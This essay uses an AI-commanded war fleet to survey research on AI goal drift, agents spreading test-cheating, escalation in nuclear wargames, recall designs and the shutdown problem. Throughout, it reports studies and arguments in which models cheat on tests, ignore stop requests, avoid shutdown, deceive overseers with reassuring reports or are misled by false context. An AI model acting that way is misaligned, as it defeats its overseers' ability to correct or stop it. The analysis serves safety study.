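Practical AI systems don't wait for proof before they act. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of certainty for the commander, but the commander could still build a successor once it was confident enough. However, small risks accumulate over repeated redesigns. If each redesign has a chance q of changing the goals, the chance that they stay the same through g redesigns is (1 − q)^g.

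| Chance that one redesign changes the goals | Goals survive 10 redesigns | Goals survive 100 | Goals survive 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Nobody knows what q would be. The commander could lower q by testing each successor, but it would have to test a mind smarter than its own.

The commander would have its own reason to resist changes to its goals, since an agent will usually get less of what it wants if its future self wants something else. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalizes it and shows that designers need not punish self-modification to prevent an ideally rational agent from changing itself in dangerous ways. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends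 the model to agents whose rationality is limited. Such an agent could approve a bad change by mistake, and it would then judge the next change by its altered goals.

A fleet's tendency to protect its goals would help home only if those goals were right at launch. A misaligned fleet would protect its goals just as carefully, and even a loyal one might treat a correction from home as a change it should resist. Menon and colleagues similarly worry that the models that best resist drift today may also be the least willing to accept correction.

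Home could forbid the commander to redesign itself and let it improve only its tools. *Paradoxes of rational agency* similarly suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, also wants a probe's AI to be capable enough to do its work but constrained in the harm it can do. The fleet could still do more thinking by running the same commander on faster hardware or running many copies of it. That might not match a truly smarter enemy, and the more copies there are, the more they can affect one another.

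### Ships that influence one another

A group of AIs can go wrong even if each one would behave well alone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment generally doesn't carry over from single agents to the groups they form. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar idea in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents (counting each working session as one agent).

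The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The rules barred them from rigging their code to pass and required them to report any task they could not complete. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them see their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. The figures below come from several of these experiments.

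| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last case approved only one of 172 cheats. A third of the agents still copied the cheat, perhaps because they learned from it how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

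Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Over three further rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest did so 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating reached only 12%.

Warnings were much more effective when they came before the cheat had been judged. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted the cheat.

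These were small programming tasks, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Models differ greatly, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating on a test is also a much smaller failure than a change of goals. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

In other conditions, though, the habit lasted. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, while 32% of agents without that history cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that baseline. Menon and colleagues' models, which inherited drift, had received their predecessor's full record. A fleet that regularly replaced its commanders might therefore do better to hand over brief notes than complete logs, though the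 new commander might then lack details it needed.

A fleet that retrained itself on its own records could make such habits permanent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training later misbehaved in unrelated tasks.

This affects whether ships could keep one another loyal. Simple majority voting protects a computer's memory because a damaged bit doesn't affect the bits it is compared with. If three commanders of different design each had an independent 10% chance of drifting, the chance of a corrupt majority would be 2.8%. But commanders that share a record don't drift independently. A police ship also has to look at the others' work to inspect it, and the agents in Vaid's experiments learned to cheat by looking at others'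 work.

Police ships would also need the power to act on what they found. Google DeepMind had 100 AI agents work on mathematical proofs, with instructions not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the system automatically added every proof it accepted to a library, and that fraudulent proofs spread through the library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents checked the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating.

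Groups of agents have also misbehaved outside experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of another company over several days. It is unclear how much the board influenced the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

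If home wants ships to police one another, it should therefore design the police ships differently from the ones they watch, allow them to inspect the shared record but not use it otherwise, and let them block an action before the rest of the fleet treats it as accepted. Vaid suggests a similar order, in which warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work. Waiting for approval would slow the fleet in battle.

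### Decades and millennia

In a campaign of decades, learning looks like the most serious of these dangers. Good engineering can make random errors negligible, and home can forbid redesign for a few decades if it accepts a less capable fleet. But home can't forbid learning without crippling the fleet, which would gain years of one-sided experience from the war before the first informed reply arrived. Ships also influence each other, so a mistaken lesson learned by one could reach all of them within days. The experiments only weakly support a forecast over decades, because they covered tens of steps and the newest models drift much less than those of 2024. But they do show that behaviour can change while the written goal and the model stay the same.

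Over millennia, redesign probably becomes the greater danger. To fight or guard an improving enemy for a thousand years, a fleet would almost certainly have to replace its commander with something smarter, and each replacement would set the standard for judging the next. With one redesign every ten years and a 1% risk of changing the goals each time, the original goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving the millennium.

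The risk that a fleet's goals will change depends on how long the fleet is active. A fleet bound for a colony 1,000 light-years away at half the speed of light would travel for 2,000 years, but its commander could be switched off for nearly all of that time while simple machinery repaired its memory. It might well arrive with its goals intact. A fleet that reached a nearby star in 20 years and then stood guard there for 1,000 years would have far more opportunity for its goals to change.

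## Deciding to attack on arrival

A fleet that arrives with its goals intact still has to decide whether to fight, and home can give it little help. Suppose it flies at half the speed of light to a colony 10 light-years away, arriving in year 20. To get an answer from home by then, it must send its question by year 6.7. At that point it still sees the colony as it was on the day of launch, so home can't answer questions about anything that happens there later before the fleet arrives.

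People at home can settle some questions before launch, such as how much an unfamiliar kind of mind matters. Only the fleet can find out whether the colony contains such minds. But people rarely know which moral questions they need to settle until they learn the facts that raise them.

### Establishing what is there

From a distance, the fleet's instruments pick up heat, spacecraft and radio traffic. These signs show how much industry the system has, but not who runs it or what they want. The factories might belong to the original rogue AI, to something that overthrew it, or to nobody, if the machines kept working after their owner failed. Home would want to examine the evidence before anyone fired. But the colony could grow much stronger in the 20 years before home's decision arrived.

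So the fleet has to act on a probability. Let p be the chance that the colony is still the enemy, S the harm of sparing an enemy, and W the harm of destroying a colony that is not one. Holding fire has an expected harm of pS, and attacking has an expected harm of (1 − p)W. Attacking does less harm when

p > W / (W + S)

Leaders who launch a war fleet are probably frightened of the colony. If they set S at nine times W, the fleet will attack whenever p exceeds 10%, so it would destroy a colony it thought was 85% likely to be harmless. It would be following its orders, even if people at home had long since calmed down and would now demand 90% certainty that the colony was dangerous.

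### Deciding whether it is still the enemy

The rogue AI may tell the fleet that its goals have changed, and this could be true, since they can drift just as the fleet's can. The fleet would then have to check the AI's goals, as home did when it tested the fleet's loyalty, but with less access to the system it is checking. It has no training records for the rogue AI. If the AI hands over its software for inspection, the fleet can't easily confirm that the same software runs the colony's factories.

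Home would want to question the AI itself, but each question in a cross-examination depends on the previous answer, and each exchange would take 20 years. Home would also have to say what the war is for. Korhonen points out that destroying a civilisation that could never become a threat does not make the attacker any safer, and may leave survivors or witnesses who do become a threat. Home should spare a colony that has truly reformed if it wants only safety, but reform would not protect the colony if home also wants to punish it. A loyal fleet ordered to remove the rogue AI might destroy it even though home would have pardoned it.

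The colony may also have split. Suppose half of its AIs have rebelled against the rest and ask the fleet for help. All of them descend from the rogue AI, so a fleet with orders to destroy its descendants would attack the rebels too, and might drive them back to the other side. A fleet with more freedom could join the rebels, but it would then be choosing who rules the system. People at home would want a say in that choice, but the civil war would continue while the fleet waited 20 years for their answer.

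### Force or a bargain

The rogue AI might offer to dismantle its launchers and admit permanent inspectors if the fleet leaves its computers alone. Home might welcome those terms, or find them monstrous if, for instance, the computers were full of suffering minds. But if the fleet waited 20 years for home's reply, the rogue AI could use that time to arm itself.

The fleet also can't promise much on home's behalf. If it agrees to a truce in year 20, the news reaches home in year 30. But people at home might have lost patience in year 25 and launched kill vehicles at nine-tenths of light speed. Those would hit the colony in year 36, and a message sent from home in year 30 could not overtake them. A careful enemy would know this and have good reason to keep some of its weapons.

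Advocates of preventive war against the Soviet Union made another argument that counts against any truce with a growing enemy. They reasoned that a war with any chance of happening would happen eventually, and that a later war would be more destructive. Korhonen recounts that in 1954 a US study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war before the Soviet arsenal became a real menace to America. The advocates lost the debate, and the nuclear war they thought inevitable has not happened.

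Their reasoning fails if the yearly chance of war falls fast enough. If it were 1% in the first year and halved each year after, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%. The fleet might have known its enemy for only a few weeks when it had to judge whether the risk under a truce would fall that way.

### Limiting the damage

Once the fleet chooses force, its decisions come hours or seconds apart. Home would most want to decide for itself how many innocent lives a victory is worth. The rogue AI might keep a billion minds in the same machines that run its defences, whether as hostages or for purposes of its own. The fleet then couldn't destroy the defences without killing those minds. It could blockade the launch sites instead, but that would be slower and would give the enemy time to recover.

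An order to cause "no unnecessary harm" would not rule out the killing, because a fleet that must win could honestly conclude that all billion deaths were necessary. The fleet might also doubt that the minds exist, since the rogue AI could run programs that plead convincingly without being sentient, and no accepted test distinguishes a sentient program from an imitation.

### Judging whether the attack worked

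After the attack, silence from the colony could mean that the rogue AI is dead or that it is hiding. Suppose the fleet thinks there is a 50% chance that something survived, and it searches with a method that would find a survivor 90% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a survivor falls to about 9%. Repeating the search helps little if the survivor is somewhere the method cannot reach.

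People at home would want to decide how much risk of a surviving replicator to accept. But even if the fleet asked them as soon as the fighting ended, a single replicator could rebuild much of the enemy's industry before the answer arrived. The fleet could reduce the risk by taking apart every moon and asteroid where one might hide. If it had orders to make certain that none survived, it would do so, and would also destroy anything harmless that lived there.

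### How the enemy could turn the fleet

The rogue AI has had decades to prepare for an attack, and it may find the fleet easier to mislead than to defeat. It could pose as harmless, or plant evidence that makes a rival faction look like the real enemy. It could feed false readings to the fleet's sensors and so corrupt the records the fleet learns from. Signatures let the fleet reject forged orders, but the rogue AI could still jam the real orders from home.

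The enemy could also try to persuade the commander with claims such as that home has fallen, that the colony now serves home's values better than the fleet does, or that the whole battle is a simulation. Some of these claims could be true, so a fleet that ignored them all would be dangerous in a different way. False context can already mislead AI models. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models that would not pick out targets in drone and satellite images did so once they thought they were playing a game.

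The problem would be much worse if the enemy captured a ship intact. The enemy could then try an argument on a working copy of the commander, wipe the copy's memory and try another. If each argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts would give the enemy a 63% chance of finding one that worked. That argument would probably work on every identical commander in the fleet. Ships should therefore erase the commander's software before the enemy can seize it.

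Home could also keep the commander from reading the enemy's messages. A separate AI with no control over weapons could read them instead and pass on only the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the colony has offered to surrender. This would make the commander much harder to manipulate, but the commander would never learn of an offer that the list didn't cover.

### AI judgement in simulated conflicts

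Nobody has tested an AI as commander of such a fleet, but researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis.

The early results were discouraging. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored how severe the actions were. All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and none significantly de-escalated later.

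In that neutral version, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and it used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the usual safety training, used them in about 7% of its actions.

Simple instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral version with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Making its output less random reduced the score by up to 48%. Home would want a restrained fleet that could still win, but the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so the experiment doesn't show whether restraint made them less likely to succeed.

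Restraint can also depend on time pressure. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models also had eight ways to concede, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

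GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of its eight games against the other models. A fleet whose enemy grows stronger every year also faces a kind of deadline. It might pass a long trial near home with no time pressure, then behave quite differently once it calculated that its chance of winning was falling.

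Payne's simulation included accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, already extreme, into all-out nuclear war. At the colony, a stray shot during negotiations could also look deliberate to the other side.

The rules explain some of this aggression. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and in at least one scenario players were warned that they might not get another opportunity. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios that contained them.

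GPT-5.2 looks much more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although they threatened to in 8% to 22% of their answers. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because a long game gives a model many chances to launch. Still, single questions could easily miss what a model does after losing for 18 turns.

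The answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and on the crisis questions a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised the only nuclear power in a two-nation contest, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

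Home could guard against unstable decisions by making the commander decide five times, each from a fresh start, and attack only if all five decisions agree. If the commander wrongly chose to attack 20% of the time, and the decisions were independent, all five would agree on attacking about three times in 10,000. This wouldn't prevent a mistake that the commander made every time.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, players choose either to attack or to do nothing, and this continues until someone attacks. A player does best by attacking while the others do nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another player attacks. Four models played 80 games of each version.

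| Version | Games that ended in war | Nearest situation at the colony |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of turns | 65% | A stand-off with one enemy |
| Three players | 81% | A colony that has split into factions |
| Two players, known last turn | 100% | A final encounter with no future relations |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 43% | Negotiation |

In the basic version of the game, nearly every war began on the first turn, before either player could learn anything about the other. Letting the players exchange messages made war less likely, even though the messages were not binding. This is some evidence for letting the fleet talk to the colony, despite the danger of manipulation, and for giving both sides reason to expect a future together.

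*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* examines the effect of light-lag in its simulation of alien civilisations. Militarist players declared war at once when news was instant, but when news was delayed they did so only against weaker neighbours. The delay changed 62% of public actions, such as declaring war or offering friendship, for militarists played by GPT-4, and 37% for those played by GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 militarists never gave up their militarism, so delay affected how they went to war more than whether they wanted to.

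We can learn little about the models' own judgement from the attacks on weaker neighbours, because the paper describes that behaviour as hard-coded. The timing is more interesting, because players with instant news attacked immediately. A fleet that has reached the colony is closer to their situation, since it no longer has to wait years for news of its enemy, while people at home are still like the players with delayed news.

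Home also shouldn't take much comfort if the commander explains itself in peaceful language. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same crisis exercises as groups of students. The models' explanations stressed cooperation and stability, but their actions became more severe from the first round to the second, as the students' did. The models also agreed with the students less over time, picking the same action 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

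### What the games leave out

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that wargames can expose an AI's failures but are not a safety case for relying on it. An AI commander that behaves well in the games may not have faced the scenarios in which it would attack wrongly. The games also use present-day models and simple rules, so their results can't give the probability that a future fleet would attack wrongly.

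League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own AI wargame between two nuclear states, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that we still don't know why AI models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this from writings on international relations, which analyse escalation more than de-escalation. If so, a fleet with different training might not tend to escalate. But if escalating is a good way to win such contests, any capable commander could work that out for itself.

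The players in these games also governed their own countries. None of them acted for a distant principal that took 20 years to answer, so the games don't test whether an AI would hold fire and ask home for instructions when it should.

### Why an AI might show more restraint

A human admiral might make this decision no better than an AI fleet would. The roboticist Arkin argues that armed robots could behave better than soldiers because they need not protect themselves. A soldier who is unsure of a target may shoot first to stay alive, while a robot can hold fire and risk being destroyed. Designers can also leave out emotions such as anger and fear.

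This argument applies better to a single scout than to a whole fleet. The mission can succeed without one scout but not without the fleet, so a commander that wants to succeed has a reason to protect the fleet even if it doesn't fear death. Fear can also be useful. Payne notes that it shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban Missile Crisis, and suggests that models may lack the horror that helps keep people from using nuclear weapons.

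Some critics would object to an AI commander however well it behaved. *Robots and Respect* reviews the debate between Arkin and his opponents and concludes that the argument that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

An AI commander would also find it easier to be patient. It does not age or get homesick, so it could watch from the edge of the system for ten years, send in unarmed scouts and let the colony fire first. The fleet's orders could require this wait. But the fleet would lose any chance of surprise, and a hostile colony would spend those years preparing for war.

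## Recalling, correcting and disbanding the fleet

People at home may want to stop a war they ordered. They might learn that the colony was harmless, see signs that the fleet has gone wrong, or change their minds. They can send messages, which arrive years late and which the fleet can ignore. Otherwise they must rely on defaults that engineers built into the fleet before launch, which need no message but can't take account of anything people at home have learned since.

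### Four ways to stop a fleet

If a fleet at a colony 10 light-years away starts killing harmless minds in year 25, light from the attacks will reach home in year 35.

If the fleet is set to keep fighting unless recalled, even a recall that home sends at once arrives in year 45, after 20 years of killing. If home's government collapses before sending the recall, or the fleet's receivers fail, the fleet never receives it and the war goes on.

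The opposite default is for the fleet to stop unless home keeps renewing its permission to fight, much as a train stops when the driver lets go of a dead man's handle. Home might send a renewal every year. When it sees the killing it stops sending them, but the renewals already on their way keep the fleet fighting until year 45 or 46. This is no faster than a recall, but the fleet also stops if home falls silent for any other reason.

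The enemy can stop the fleet by jamming the signal, and ordinary faults could also end the war by accident. If each yearly signal has a 10% chance of getting lost and the fleet stops at the first missed signal, there is an 88% chance that faults will stop it within 20 years. If it stops only after three missed signals in a row, that chance falls below 2%. But a fleet that has gone wrong then has two more years before it stops, and the enemy can still win by jamming for three years instead of one.

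A fleet could instead expire on a fixed date, say in year 60. Nobody can jam a date, and a hostile government that seizes power at home can't extend it. But the fleet would expire even in the middle of a battle, and an enemy that learned the date would only have to survive until then. A deadline might also make the commander reckless, as it seemed to make GPT-5.2 in Payne's nuclear games. The fleet could be designed to accept extensions by radio, but an enemy could jam or forge those like any other message.

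In the last design, which doesn't depend on home, the fleet carries several separately built commanders and can attack only if all of them agree. If each of three commanders had an independent 10% chance of being disloyal, there would be a 0.1% chance that all three were disloyal. However, there would be a 27% chance that at least one was disloyal and could block a justified attack. The commanders might also share a flaw, or one might corrupt the others during their decades together.

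| Design | If the enemy jams messages | If the enemy forges messages | If enemies capture home's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unless recalled | The fleet fights on, even if home has recalled it | A false recall ends the war | They can recall the fleet |
| Stop unless renewed | The fleet stops | False renewals keep it fighting | They can stop it or keep it fighting |
| Expire on a fixed date | No effect | No effect | No effect |
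| Several commanders must agree | They can still act, unless the enemy jams the links between them | The forgery must fool every commander to start an attack | No effect, unless the commanders also take orders from home |

The rogue AI could stop a fleet that needs renewals by jamming them, which may take little more than a powerful transmitter. To stop a fleet that continues until recalled, it would have to forge home's orders. Recalls therefore protect the fleet better against the enemy, although renewals protect home better against its own fleet. Either system would benefit from a late expiry date, which would limit how long a mistake can last.

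### Hiroo Onoda and the problem of proof

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer, to Lubang Island in the Philippines with orders to hamper the enemy and never surrender. Japan surrendered the following year, but Onoda and three other soldiers thought the leaflets announcing it were an Allied trick. They also dismissed a printed surrender order from their general and, later, letters and photographs from their families.

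One of the four surrendered in 1950, and two died in shoot-outs, in 1954 and 1972. In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him the war was over. Onoda would not stop without an order from a superior officer. The Japanese government traced his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, who flew to Lubang and read out the order. Onoda laid down his arms in March, nearly 29 years after the war ended. He and his companions had killed about 30 islanders.

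Onoda's suspicion was reasonable, since an enemy might well drop false leaflets. But once he had decided the enemy was forging news, more news could not change his mind, because a forger could have produced all of it. He finally accepted an order from Taniguchi, whom he had trusted since before the war ended. That depended on luck, because Taniguchi could easily have died by 1974, and the army both men had served no longer existed.

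Before launch, home can equip the fleet to verify orders by digital signature, so that it doesn't need someone like Taniguchi to deliver them. Home keeps a secret key for signing messages, and the fleet carries a matching public key that can check signatures but not make them. An enemy that captured a ship would learn nothing that helped it forge an order. Each order would also need a date and a serial number, or the enemy could record a genuine ceasefire order and replay it in a later battle.

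Signatures depend on hard mathematical problems, and the rogue AI would have decades to work on them. As a second check, home could choose a long random number before launch and give the fleet only a scrambled version of it. To recall the fleet, home would reveal the number, and the fleet would scramble it and check that the result matched the version it already had. An enemy would then have to defeat two different methods. But each added check makes the fleet more likely to reject a genuine order because something at home was lost or damaged.

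Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured a version of Onoda's problem in current AI models. They inserted requests to stop into records of unfinished programming work, gave seven models a tool for checking the requests' signatures, and ran 63,000 tests. They also ran tests without signatures and planted false requests in files that the models read as they worked. The table gives their results for one set of tasks.

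| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with a signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without one | Obeyed a planted request, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
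| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that were hardest to fool also tended to ignore genuine requests, as Onoda did. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception. Signatures helped most models a great deal, though the tests were short programming tasks and no enemy was trying to break the signatures.

Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and still carried on. In tests built from real developers' conversations, models ignored only 1.4% of requests, but in about 61% of those cases they had already verified the request. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed stopping because it had finished its work but not yet submitted it. A fleet that had nearly won its war might also postpone stopping.

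### When the order is genuine but home has changed

A signature shows which key signed a message, but not who used it. The rogue AI might have agents at home, or a faction might seize power and use the fleet for its own ends. Home could divide the key among seven people in different places and require any five of them to sign. Over decades all seven would need successors, and a patient conspirator could try to choose who replaced them.

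A government that has honestly changed its values would also pass every check, and it should, because people at home are entitled to change their minds about a war. But a peaceful reform and a coup could both reach the fleet as a sudden change of policy with a valid signature. To tell them apart, the fleet would have to judge politics at home from 10-year-old news. A fleet allowed to reject any government it considered illegitimate could also use that power to avoid orders it disliked.

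Home could limit the damage by making some orders easier to give than others. For instance, the fleet might accept a stop order from five key holders but never a new target, so that a captured government could not turn it against another colony. The rogue AI's agents could still save the colony by stopping the fleet. That seems the better risk, because home could send another fleet but could not undo an attack on the wrong star system.

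### Why an agent with a goal resists being stopped

Home also needs the fleet to obey an order that the fleet knows is genuine. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. Such an AI must let its makers alter it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety devices that break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve its makers' control when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

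A fleet recalled halfway through its mission will remove less of the colony, so it has much the same reason to resist a recall as to protect its goals from change.

Home could try to fix this by rewarding the fleet for stopping, but Soares and colleagues show that unless the fleet values obeying a recall exactly as much as finishing the war, it has a reason to prevent or provoke one. Suppose it values finishing the war at 100. If it values obeying a recall at 60, it gains by preventing one, perhaps by sending home reassuring reports. If it values obeying at 140, it gains by provoking a recall, perhaps by committing an atrocity where home will see it.

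*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed aiming for that balance. It imagines an AI wired to explosives, with someone holding the detonator in case the AI misbehaves. An ordinary AI has a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person, but making it indifferent to the explosion removes that reason.

But a fleet that is indifferent to recall has no reason to keep its recall system working either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an AI might gain slightly by using its shutdown button's resources for something else. A fleet short of metal could dismantle its long-range antenna with no ill intent. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

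*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that the more patient an agent is, the harder it is to keep it able to be shut down. For example, an agent that wants to discover facts might prefer discovering 101 later to discovering 50 now. Under some assumptions that look modest, it would give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent would give up even more. A war fleet has to be extremely patient because it invests for decades before it wins anything, so it would also have a strong reason to invest in avoiding recall.

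*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes a possible way to keep a fleet from resisting recall. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. A fleet trained this way would prefer a 30-year campaign that destroys ten launchers to a 30-year campaign that destroys five. But it would have no preference between a 30-year campaign and a 40-year one, however well either went. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. It would therefore use no resources to prevent a recall.

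This appeals to home because it could work even if the fleet's other goals were wrong. Thornley and coauthors have trained simple agents to behave this way by giving them less reward when they keep choosing lives of the same length. An agent could still block its shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of its shutdown button, so Thornley recommends several ways to shut it down. Exact copies of the agent would inherit its neutrality, but redesigned successors might not. *Human Control* (2023) counts an AI as shut down only if any subagents it has created have shut down too.

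Training agents for neutrality lowers their performance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a small game in which an agent can press a button for more time to collect coins. Ordinary agents learn to press it, while agents trained for neutrality press it only some of the time, however many coins the extra time would bring.

The drawback could be worse for a war fleet, because the enemy can also end its life early by destroying it. A fleet that was neutral about all early endings might protect its individual ships, which are useful in a campaign of any length, but neglect threats to the whole force. Home wants the fleet to resist destruction by the enemy but accept shutdown by home. To learn that distinction, the fleet must know who home is, which makes POST much less simple.

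Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard as these arguments suggest. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about harm should take the request into account.

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of 13 models avoided shutdown at least 88% of the time to finish a list of maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The resistance disappeared in a follow-up at DeepMind, where researchers told three models exactly how to shut themselves down. Home should therefore spell out in advance what a recall requires and that it overrides the mission. These instructions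 may work less well on a fleet, which might have to abandon decades of work rather than a few maths problems.

### What decades of delay change

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that an AI would willingly accept shutdown. In its model, a robot wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by asking, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

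Suppose a fleet thinks an attack has a 60% chance of being worth +100 to home and a 40% chance of being worth −100. If it attacks without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If it asks first and home always knows the right answer, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60, because home would forbid a bad attack. Asking therefore adds 40.

Now suppose that home answers correctly only with probability r, whether the attack is good or bad. The expected value of asking becomes

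0.6 × r × 100 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 100 = 100r − 40

Asking home is worth more than 20 only if r, the chance that home is right, is above 60%. Even if home were right 90% of the time, asking would be worth 50, a gain of only 30. The fleet would have to weigh that gain against the harm of waiting 20 years for the answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an unreliable human to a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car, which should not give the child an off switch. People at home, however wise they are, would be in the toddler's position on any question about the battle, because they would know so much less than the fleet.

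*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the human and the AI know different things. The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. But if the AI knows everything the human knows, it can do equally well by never deferring, even though both want the same outcome.

When an order from home reaches the fleet, the information about the colony it was based on is at least 20 years old, and the fleet could have seen all of it long before.

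Home knows more than the fleet about what has happened at home. The fleet's other news from home is at least as old as a newly arrived order, so the order may be the first it hears that people have made peace or come to see the colony's minds as worth protecting. A loyal fleet has good reason to obey a recall based on such a change, and less reason to obey one based on home's assessment of the battlefield. Home should therefore explain why it is recalling the fleet, though a fleet that didn't want to stop could use any doubtful reason as an excuse to disobey.

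When an AI and a human each know something the other does not, the AI's best policy may be to ask about only some decisions. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an AI helps someone delete files but doesn't know which operating system the computer runs. Its average payoff is 1 if it always asks before running code, and 1.75 if it runs the code that can do little damage and asks only about the code that might crash the computer. Similarly, a fleet might move its ships freely but ask before destroying a moon. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or letting the two sides exchange limited messages, can make the AI defer less, so a better radio link would not necessarily make the fleet more obedient.

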